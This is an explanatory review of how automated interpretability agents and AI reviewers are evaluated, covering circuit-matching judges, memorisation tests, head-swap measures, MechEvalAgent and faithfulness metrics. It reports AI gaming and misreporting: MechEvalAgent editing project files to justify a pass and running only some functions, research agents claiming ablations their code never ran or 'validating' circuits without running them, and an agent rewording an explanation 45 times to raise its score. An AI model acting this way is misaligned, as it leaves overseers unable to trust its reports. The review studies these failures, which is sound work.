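Chen's results on ordinary text are an example of fuller reporting because they include baselines. Jev's correlation was 0.331, compared with 0.013 for shuffled explanations, 0.015 for the best rule that always picks the same position, and 0.166 for a predictor that knows each passage's average activation. Jev's lead over that last predictor is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. But 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from predicting which tokens within a passage were active, which the passage averages can't help predict.

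## Comparing an explanation with published human work

Researchers have worked out by hand what the parts of several circuits do. An automated system can analyse the same circuits, and a judge can compare its explanations with the human ones. This comparison also covers what a component contributes to the output, whereas prediction scores mostly test claims about when it is active. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such a test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The results were respectable, but the researchers then found several reasons to distrust them.

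### A research agent and six circuits

The system starts with a circuit that people have already located, so it has to explain the components but not find them. Its research agent, Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts for the task and studies one component at a time with four tools:

- *Attention patterns* list the tokens that a head attends to from a given position.
- The *logit lens* translates a component's output into the next tokens it would favour.
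- *Activation patching* is the test that Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers, replacing a component's activation with the one from a different prompt.
- A position tool numbers the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can aim the other three.

In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes down several hypotheses and picks experiments to tell them apart, including experiments on sentences it writes itself. Its instructions require patching. After an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls, it writes a short description of the component. Claude then groups components that do the same job, using only the descriptions and the evidence summarised with them.

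Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses.

| Task | Network | Components | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads and 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
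| Naming the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

(An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.)

They also tested a single-pass system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its descriptions without choosing any experiments.

### Scoring the match

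GPT-5 served as the judge. It read a machine-written description alongside all the human descriptions for that circuit and picked the human one that fitted best. Haklay and colleagues calculated three measures:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose descriptions the judge matches to the right human group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* starts from the description of a whole machine-made group. The judge matches it to a human group, and the score is the share of the members that belong there, averaged over the machine's groups.
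- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions. It pairs machine groups with human groups, one to one, in whichever way gives the most agreement, and counts the share of components that fall in matching groups.

Suppose people sorted five heads into movers (A, B and C) and detectors (D and E), while the machine grouped A with B, and C with D and E. If the judge matches these groups to movers and detectors, cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 0.83. Component assignment accuracy is 4/5, and it would still be 4/5 if the machine had described both groups wrongly.

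Both systems scored fairly high, but neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent did about as well as the single-pass system, so being able to run experiments did not consistently improve its results.

Some of these scores are easier to get than they seem. In the task about years, the human researchers put all the heads in one group and all the MLPs in the other, so a system could sort them perfectly without running any experiments. In the box task, 40 of the 64 entries are "value fetchers", so a system that gave every head that description would be right 63% of the time.

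The judge also has to pick the closest human description even when none fits well. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small picks out the human recipient of an action and doesn't work for companies or other non-human things. "Name mover" is clearly the closest of the six human descriptions. But the agent's description resembles the giver-and-receiver story, which Wang and colleagues' experiments count against. The same head also copies capital letters in the acronym task. The agent's description would still get full credit if the judge matched it to "name mover".

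### Credit for the investigation

Two systems that reach the same description get the same score, even if one tested rival explanations and the other guessed. On the Mary-and-John task, the agent tried sentences with different verbs, sentences in which both people act, and one about a company and its client. The single-pass system could do none of this. Haklay and colleagues consider such testing a key advantage of the agent, but their measures can't capture it directly. Still, better testing should sometimes produce better descriptions. Either it didn't here, or the human descriptions are too coarse for the improvement to show.

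Parkhamchuk and Payne found the same problem in *automating interpretability with agents*, where they scored explanations of sparse autoencoder features by prediction. Across 27 features, their agent's explanations averaged 81.6% and those from a standard single-pass pipeline averaged 83.8%. Explanations by human experts, who could prompt the network and alter its features, averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, the pipeline's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

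Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human explanations are more accurate and that the qualifications confuse the scorer. Their judgment is weak evidence because they used their own criteria, but their agent's behaviour supports it. On one feature, the agent spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further.

### When the human description is incomplete

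A mismatch with the published account counts as the machine's error, even though the published account may be wrong. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. An AI agent's experiments did not consistently find this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

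That is much more often than would happen by chance in a long passage, so the label has some basis. Tigges and colleagues were also describing the head's role in one task, not its behaviour on all text. They mainly studied how circuits develop during training, and analysed this circuit only briefly, to confirm that it resembled the one in GPT-2 small. Another study then used the label from this quick check as part of its answer key.

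The value fetchers in LLaMA-7B are a larger example. According to the published account, these heads attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 heads on 500 prompts. Only 12 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the prompts, and one did so in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first more than half the time. But replacing a head's activation with one from another prompt noticeably raised the probability of the right answer in at most 18% of cases, so few of the heads were making the right answer less likely. "Value fetcher" may be a poor description of many individual heads, even if it fairly describes what they achieve together.

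A human label can also be right but too narrow. Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 of GPT-2 small a negative name mover because it lowers the correct name's score. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later found that the head does something similar on all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

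An agent that discovered copy suppression independently could at best tie with one that wrote "negative name mover", and it could score lower. The reference for Pythia-160M puts negative name movers, copy suppression heads that hurt performance and copy suppression heads that help in three separate groups. An agent that grouped them together because of what they have in common would lose marks.

### Judges that overrule the reference

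A judge is generally more accurate when given a reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that the improvement is modest when the prompt only includes the reference, and clearer when the prompt also explains how to use it. But a judge may also have its own assessment of the answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade answers against them. The change would not affect a judge that followed the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The worst failures were rejections of answers that matched the new reference. When the researchers instead used the judge's own answer as the reference, the problem almost disappeared.

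GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points, which is reassuring about using it to judge circuits. But deciding whether two short answers name the same person is much easier than deciding whether two paragraphs describe the same mechanism. A judge that reliably follows the reference will also reliably grade by the reference's mistakes, including the incorrect label on head 2.6.

### Answers from memory

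Published circuits are also a flawed test because the models may have read about them. Given one example sentence and the circuit's name, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the main groups of heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, mostly with the correct numbers, without running an experiment. GPT-5 recalled less. It named heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers but got only one of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and it credited the study to the wrong organisation.

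This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and neither system reproduced the published groups perfectly. Most of Claude's descriptions also did not use the published terms, although the single-pass system once called head 9.9 a "name mover". A judge's memory could matter too. The agent's summary for head 9.9 opens with the layer and head number, so a judge that received it unedited could match it to the published group by number alone.

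A model can also guess well without having seen the answer. Claude said it did not recognise the box circuit, but still sketched an algorithm much like the published one. Researchers have described only a few kinds of attention heads in detail, so a model trained on the field's papers has a short list to choose from.

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned:

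noisy result = (1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result

At *α* = 0 the agent sees the true results, and at *α* = 1 it sees only values in random order. A system that reproduced the circuit from memory would do equally well at every value of *α*. On the Mary-and-John task, both systems became clearly less accurate, but only when *α* exceeded 0.7.

The fall is good evidence that both systems use the experimental results. The flat stretch before it is harder to explain. The systems could be filling gaps from memory, or the results could still be clear enough to interpret. A rough calculation suggests that the second is possible. In one of the agent's prompts, head 9.9 gave 0.81 of its attention to the right name. At *α* = 0.7, that name keeps about 0.24, while an arbitrary token receives about 0.57. A single prompt would be misleading, but if the shuffling differs between prompts,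 the arbitrary token changes each time while the right name keeps appearing. An agent that compares ten prompts could find the pattern without relying on memory.

The fall also does not rule out that the agent uses memory when the results are clean, because a model may rely on both memory and the results, and stop using memory only when the results no longer make sense. It would be more informative to label another head's results as head 9.9's, give them to the agent, and see which head it describes.

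### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to build new circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained so that their weights looked natural. One calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In that transformer, one component marks each "x" and another averages the marks. The program specifies the correct role of every component, so nobody has to rely on a human interpretation of the network. Khan and colleagues left out two versions of the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember the answer.

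Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each description from 0 to 1, and only the lower score counted. These scores agreed well with human ratings (kappa = 0.76). The best of four agents averaged 0.59 for its descriptions of components and identified the overall task in 83% of circuits.

Experiments helped here, but only slightly. Without the hypothesis-testing step, the share of tasks that agents identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, and their description scores fell by 0.01 to 0.07. The benefit might have been larger if agents had not so often designed tests that missed part of the hypothesis or written code that crashed.

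Success on constructed circuits may not carry over to ordinary networks. The agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro described the constructed circuits best, but when it described a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged seven of its descriptions wrong and only one fully correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had scored almost the same on the constructed circuits, got eight right and none wrong.

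### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no reference answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the network does. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on from there (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and defined the distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ as

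dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½[√JSD_KQ(*h*₁, *h*₂) + √JSD_OV(*h*₁, *h*₂)]

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the swap changes the network's next-token probabilities, and is zero if they stay the same. The researchers used 40 prompts from each task.

They then scored each grouping by its average *silhouette*. If *a* is a head's average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group, its silhouette is

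*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

For example, a head that is 0.20 from its own group and 0.25 from the nearest other group scores 0.2. Random groupings tend to score below zero, because one of the other groups is usually closer to the head than its own.

| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent (average) | Single-pass (average) | Link with expert agreement (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
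| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The task about years is missing, presumably because the test covers only heads and all of that circuit's heads are in one group. The expert groupings beat the random ones on every task tested, which suggests that the distance measures something real. The machine groupings mostly score between the two.

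The last column gives Kendall's *τ*, a rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette and its component assignment accuracy. It is positive and statistically significant for four tasks, but on Pythia-160M there is essentially no relationship (*p* = 0.81). That circuit has the doubtful previous-token head and the overlapping suppression groups, so the expert grouping may be at fault. The problem could equally be the swap test, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

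Because scores vary a lot between runs, Haklay and colleagues suggest using the test to choose the most coherent of several groupings. The best acronym groupings from both systems reached 0.30, compared with the experts' 0.16. Some of that gap is luck, because choosing the highest-scoring of many runs favors those that happened to score high.

A small distance also doesn't prove that two heads do the same job. Swapping two heads that hardly affect the output will change little, even if they do different jobs. Backup heads could hide the damage from a swap, as they did when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers. And two heads that behave alike on 40 sentences about Mary and John may differ elsewhere.

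The test's most important limit is that its calculation doesn't use the descriptions. It can support the claim that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 belong together, but the group's score is the same whether they are described as copying names, identifying the recipient of a gift or counting commas.

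## Reviewers that run the code

A newly discovered circuit has no published answer for a judge to compare with. But it usually comes with code, which a reviewer can run to check whether it works, does what the paper describes and gives the same numbers again. Human reviewers seldom do this because it takes hours. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer for interpretability research that runs the code. The paper compares its verdicts with those of human experts and of versions of the system that could not run the code.

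### What the system receives and checks

MechEvalAgent works from a plan (the goal, hypothesis and intended method), a report of the results, the code and data, and a walkthrough that explains how to run the code. It needs the plan because a research agent may start with one method, switch to another that gives a more flattering result, and report only the second. In an earlier post on the project, *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) also want agents to record their dead ends, which show whether the agents revised their hypotheses when the evidence went against them. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so for human projects Bai and colleagues extracted one from the paper.

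The system runs on Claude Code. Separate agents work through 23 yes-or-no checks of three kinds:

- *Coherence* (9 checks). The conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are not trivially small, the researchers justify their choices, and the main results come with a measure of uncertainty. Four of the checks ask whether a research agent did what its instructions required, so they don't apply to human projects.
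- *Reproducibility* (11 checks). The code runs, computes what it should and contains nothing redundant or irrelevant, and a fresh attempt gives the same results.
- *Generalisability* (3 checks). The finding holds for another model and for new data, and any new method works on a similar task.

For the fresh attempt, a *replicator* agent redoes the experiments from the plan, code and walkthrough. It can't see the report, so it can't copy the numbers. Another agent then compares the two sets of results and the conclusions drawn from them. The results must agree to within 5%. This second agent also looks for signs that the replicator relied on outside sources or memory, which is a real risk when models can already describe the circuit being studied.

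Bai and colleagues ran every review three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. This rule catches more faults than a single run but raises more false alarms. Suppose a single run catches a real fault 60% of the time and flags sound work 10% of the time. If the runs are independent, the rule raises these figures to 94% and 27%. A majority vote would give 65% and 3%.

### Thirty projects

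The study covered 30 projects. In ten, a research agent received the goal and hypothesis of an established study, such as the one on the Mary-and-John circuit, and had to test the hypothesis. In another ten, the agent investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were repositories by human researchers, including work on a chess-playing network and on editing facts stored in language models.

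MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in 93% of the projects, a coherence failure in 80% and a generalisability failure in 10%. Not all of these failures are serious. The most common, in 80% of projects, was reporting the main results without error bars or another measure of uncertainty. In 73% of projects, the code failed the check that it runs without errors, but research agents often fixed an error in the next block of code, which does no harm to the final result. A more worrying failure, in 37% of projects, was that the replicated numbers differed from the originals by more than 5%.

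Three human experts used the same checklist, reran the code and recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 more. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time on each kind of check. The experts spent an average of 1 hour on each replication, 2.3 hours on each open-ended project and 3.35 hours on each human repository. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

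### A circuit that kept −4.2%

One research agent looked for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. It had tested the circuit by measuring the right name's average lead over the wrong name in the circuit alone, as a percentage of the lead in the full network. The circuit in the original study scored 87%. The agent's circuit scored −4.2%, which means the wrong name was slightly ahead on average.

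MechEvalAgent failed this project on four of the five checks of internal consistency. The project passed the fifth because the research agent had carried out every step of its plan. The human expert noted only that the justification was insufficient. MechEvalAgent overstated its case by calling the circuit "worse than random". A circuit with no preference would score about zero, and the research agent had given no error bars to show whether −4.2% was any different. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent remembered the published finding and wrote the conclusion it expected to reach.

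Catching this contradiction didn't require running any code, because the number was already in the agent's notebook. But a text-only reviewer could have caught it only if the report had also included the number.

Tan's talk on the project, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes an agent that made a more basic mistake on a similar task. To "validate" a circuit, the agent only checked whether each component was on a list of permitted ones, and never ran the network. Other agents claimed to have disabled components, but their code contained no such experiment.

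### A correlation from 20 examples

The second case did require a rerun. An agent studying how GPT-2 small completes acronyms evaluated its circuit with a correlation and reported 0.66. The replicator got 0.72, and the mismatch appeared in all three reviews, but the human expert found no problem. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so in its report, while the replicator had followed the stated instructions and used the whole dataset.

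The full dataset gave the better result, so the agent had not picked examples to make its circuit look good. The gap of 0.06 may also be due to chance, since the correlation's standard error is about 0.13 if it was calculated across the 20 examples. A fixed tolerance of 5% is too strict for a noisy measurement like this and may be too lenient for a precise one. A better tolerance would depend on the uncertainty of the original result, which most of these projects didn't report.

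### How much the agreement proves

Agreement above 80% is less impressive than it sounds because the experts passed most of the work. On the checklist, they gave 87 failing verdicts out of roughly 620 across the 30 projects, or about 14%. A reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time.

Balanced accuracy gives the system more credit. If the experts were always right, MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the real failures and passed about 90% of the sound work, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. (The charts in the paper imply slightly different counts, with 69 failures found by both, 17 only by the experts and 68 only by the system, but the balanced accuracy is the same.)

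That calculation counts all of the system's additional failures as false alarms, whereas Bai and colleagues present them as problems that people missed. Each view is partly right. The undisclosed use of 20 examples was a real problem. But the system and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant, mostly because the system objected to repeated blocks that the experts accepted. This check accounts for about 20 disagreements, so perhaps a third of the additional failures are about untidy code. Some of these failures are plainly mistaken. The instructions exempted code that corrects an earlier error, but the system sometimes marked such code as redundant even when it described the code as a correction in its explanation.

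The experts also gave the system's evaluations an average rating of at least 4.7 out of 5 for each kind of check. But they had read the system's reasons first, and a plausible explanation can make a judge more willing to accept a wrong answer, as Cai and colleagues found with language models. The ratings therefore show that the experts found the reasons convincing, which is weaker evidence than if they had found the same faults independently.

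Only one expert reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed, and the system's agreement rate has no human benchmark. All three experts were authors of the paper. Outside experts might agree with the system less often, since they would not share the authors' understanding of what each check means.

The experts were better at some things. In a project on multilingual instructions, one expert noticed that the agent had credited a neuron with an effect of +0.13 across the whole task, although the number came from translation alone. The system was right in another project, where the expert wrongly criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without justification. The code made the switch only when the first model failed to load.

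### The same projects without the code

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the system. One could read the whole repository but not run anything, and the other could read only the final report. The table gives each version's agreement with the experts.

| | Full system | Could not run code | Report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 89% | not tested | 85% |
| Reproducibility | 81% | 57% | 26% |
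| Generalisability | 81% | 20% | 24% |

The report-only version averages about 45% agreement, but it judged what it read better than this figure suggests. On coherence it did almost as well as the full system. Its agreement fell sharply on questions that a report can't answer, such as whether a finding holds for another model. The checklist allowed only a pass or a fail, and both restricted versions mostly gave a fail when they couldn't check something. On the generalisability checks they failed 75–90% of projects. Much of the drop in agreement would probably disappear if the reviewers could answer "cannot tell".

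In one of the coherence checks, the full system found that the code departed from the plan in 23% of projects. The report-only version, which had neither the plan nor the code, found no such departures. The text-only reviewer was too harsh elsewhere, but here it gave false reassurance, which is more dangerous.

### A reviewer that wants to pass the work

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the problem, but the system still occasionally changed code it was supposed to copy exactly, or ran only some of the functions. This could make broken code appear to work, so a pass is reliable only if the log shows that the original code ran.

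The system also tended to avoid negative feedback and to resolve ambiguities in the checklist in a project's favour. Counting a failure in any of the three runs as a failure helps to offset this, unless all three resolve an ambiguity in the project's favour. However, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4% under a majority vote, which suggests that the experts disagreed with many of the failures found in only one run.

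### A reproducible result and a wrong mechanism

Most of the checklist concerns whether the code runs, the numbers match and the conclusions follow from them. A project could pass all these checks and still describe the mechanism wrongly. For example, an agent that tested head 9.9 only on ordinary sentences could pass with the giver-and-receiver explanation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites two published papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour.

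The coherence checks can expose a wrong mechanism when a project already contains the evidence against it. In a project on how models recognise unanswerable questions, the agent had disabled its proposed circuit and, for comparison, random components. Disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling the random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit is important. MechEvalAgent pointed out the contradiction, but it relied on the agent having run the comparison.

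Only the generalisability checks require new evidence about the finding itself, and they are easy to pass. The system gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one confirming example is enough to pass. If a false claim had an even chance of appearing to hold on each attempt, it would pass 88% of the time. Some tests checked only whether the early layers of another model had a similar function, which the experts considered insufficient. Bai, Holtzman and Tan had already written in their post that the agent that designed these tests "often misses the point".

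All the generalisability failures were in human repositories. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code written for particular architectures, so even these failures may reflect problems with the code more than with the findings.

### Later systems

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with outside experts, but later work on other kinds of machine learning research tests parts of the approach. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct numbers come from the wrong code. They started with 188 repositories produced by research agents and had to exclude 92, mostly because data or trained models were missing. Of the remaining 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but in eight of these the code did not match what the agent had claimed. Running the code could not reveal these mismatches, but their system, ReAgent, caught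 seven of the eight by comparing the code with the claims.

Access to the code was not enough by itself. Based on the published rates, ReAgent's balanced accuracy at spotting mismatches between code and claims was 0.79. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, had the same underlying model, files and computing environment, but its balanced accuracy was 0.49, no better than chance. Codex caught 19 of the 28 faulty repositories but also flagged 47 of the 68 sound ones.

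Running code helped less in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system for reviewing research papers. The system labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, so it doesn't have to guess when evidence is missing. On 28 papers with code, it labelled 6.5% of faulty claims as supported when it could run the code and 8.0% when it couldn't. One reason for the small difference is that running the code often produced no usable evidence. The system completed at least one experiment for 14 of the papers, and only 8 had a result that matched the data, metric and model in a claim. Removing the system's check of experimental design had a larger effect, raising the same error rate from 6.8% to 12.7% on the full set of 300 papers.

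Running the code helped in individual cases. One paper described a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. Yue and colleagues' system ran the program with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and it passed the same description to its renderer both times. A simpler reviewer that read only the paper and the code's documentation had labelled the claim that text controls the scene as supported.

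The study also tested the system's additional findings more carefully than Bai and colleagues did. Graduate students with reviewing experience checked findings that human reviewers had missed, all presented in a common format that hid which system had produced them. They accepted 84.6% of FactReview's findings and 72.9% of Codex's.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against the result. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026), four agents tried to reproduce one main result from each of 100 recent papers. Even when the researchers had released their code, data and trained models, the best agent succeeded on only 14 of 34 papers. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, so many agents stopped long before they had to. None of the four was among the strongest models, and better ones would presumably succeed more often. MechEvalAgent's replicator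 rarely had trouble rebuilding an experiment, but many of its projects involved small networks. A project on a large network could easily fail because of the replicator's mistakes if any failure in three runs counts against it.

Salunkhe and colleagues also used a stronger test of their automated grader. Three people graded all 396 runs that had started, without seeing the grader's scores. On whether a run had reproduced its result, the grader had an F1 score of 0.82 against the human verdicts. (F1 is high only if the grader finds most of the successes and most of the successes it reports are real.)

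*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor in interpretability, a research agent with a built-in verification agent. The verification agent traces results back to completed experiments, then tests whether supported conclusions hold with a different method, dataset or model. This may be a harder test than finding one confirming example. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 separately scored how reliably the system carried out experiments when it tried to reproduce 16 published papers. Those scores don't measure how often the verification agent would reject a false mechanism.

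## What interventions on the network can and cannot settle

A reviewer with access to the network can choose its own interventions, changing an internal part and observing the effect on the output, whereas one that reruns a project's code repeats experiments that someone else chose.

### Ablating and patching head 9.9

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. To ablate head 9.9 on the sentence about Mary and John, a reviewer runs GPT-2 small normally up to layer 9, replaces the head's output at the last word with an uninformative value, and runs the later layers on the result. The usual measure is the right name's lead over the wrong one in the network's raw scores for the next token. Wang and colleagues found an average lead of 3.56 in the intact network. A lead of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

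Zero is the simplest uninformative value to substitute for a head's output, but later layers may rely on the usual output, so a zero can cause damage unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that some name belongs at the end and removes only the information about which one.

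*Activation patching* uses an activation from another input as the replacement. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered sentence that lacks the relevant information, and save those activations too.
3. Run one of the two sentences again, but give the head its activation from the other.

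Putting the altered activation into the original sentence tests whether the network needs the head. Putting the original activation into the altered sentence tests whether the head can restore the right answer by itself. The two tests can give different results, for example when backup heads take over.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a narrower version called path patching, which changes only what one component sends directly to another. Patching head 9.9 reduced the right name's lead, which shows that something in the head's output favours that name. Only the separate copying test shows that the output contains a copy of the name. To find out what influences the name movers, the researchers patched the paths into them from four earlier heads. The name movers then attended more to the repeated name, which supports the claim that those four heads normally direct attention away from it.

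*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a set of standards for such claims, separates "head 9.9 is in the circuit" from "head 9.9 is a name mover". Ablation can support the first claim but can't by itself support the second, however large the effect, because rival accounts of the head's job, such as the giver-and-receiver story, also predict an effect. The evidence against that story came from testing the model on new sentences, not from changing its internals.

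### High-scoring explanations that failed

In 2023, soon after OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, Jing Huang and colleagues showed that explanations with good prediction scores can fail on new inputs and in causal tests. For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that, by their count, had a score of at least 0.8.

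The researchers first tested the explanations on new text. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. On average, 64% of the fitting examples activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating examples fitted the explanation. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

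The explanations were still far better than random ones, which scored zero on a combined measure. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 had written the explanations from each neuron's strongest activations.

Such explanations earned high scores partly because some words are rare. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts will, and the explanation can get a perfect score. A test that deliberately includes both years would show that the explanation is wrong about 2001. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the original score and accuracy on the new test was −0.1, but the sample included only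 scores above 0.8, so a strong correlation was very unlikely.

The causal test used tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". A reviewer records a neuron's activation when the year is 2000, then inserts it when the year is 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ran this kind of test for numbers, verbs, times and locations, on single neurons and on groups. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing the neurons whose activity best matched the concept worked much better. No single neuron changed the network's behaviour on any task.

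These results show that the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons matter. They don't show that every explanation was false, because a neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. The researchers suspected that single neurons are the wrong unit to explain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is more favourable to neurons, finding that relatively few can make up a circuit. It evaluates a set of neurons by how ablation changes the output, without using any descriptions. Both findings can therefore be right, because a few neurons may perform most of the computation even if GPT-4's explanations fail to identify them.

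### One circuit, many scores

The Mary-and-John circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead on its own, but that figure depends on how the researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind any such score:

- the size of the parts, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to replace a part's entire output or only what it sends along one connection
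- the replacement value
- the word positions at which to make the replacement
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

When Miller and colleagues varied some of these choices, the same circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means that the circuit favored the wrong name over the right one. The score rose when they replaced single connections instead of whole outputs, and fell when they made replacements at every word position.

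The circuit's score, its lead as a percentage of the full network's, also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full network's leads on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the leads first gives 2.25 divided by 2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 112.5%. The second method also gave much higher figures for the real circuit, and scores varied so much between sentences that the average was good even though the circuit matched the network poorly on many of them.

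Some of these choices have no correct answer because the options test different things. Replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the network needs to produce the right name, including whatever makes it predict a name at all. Replacing them with averages tests only how the network chooses the name, given that it will predict one. Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which never vary between inputs, so a zero destroys information that a value from another input would preserve. Three circuit-finding programs appeared to make mistakes when the answer key was based on zeros, but all three were perfect when it was based on the kind of replacement they used. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, accordingly reports results for several replacement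 methods.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score can at least identify the better of two equally large circuits. On most tasks, "better" meant giving the same answer as the full network more often on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated discovery methods, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test on edited versions of published circuits, the error rate for a task about years was 4.4% when replacing activations with values from other prompts and 53.4% when replacing them with zeros. But zeros did better than averages when the published Mary-and-John circuit was compared with edited versions, with an error rate of 3.9% against 33.9%.

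Geng and colleagues also relied on an intervention to judge which circuit was better. They measured behaviour while replacing signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts, so scores based on zeros or averages were always likely to disagree more with their judgement. When both measurements used values from other prompts, the losses on the edited circuits were usually small, averaging 2.75 percentage points for Mary and John. But the researchers also found direct evidence that the replacements cause errors. Restoring some of the network's normal signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong choices that they had selected for the test.

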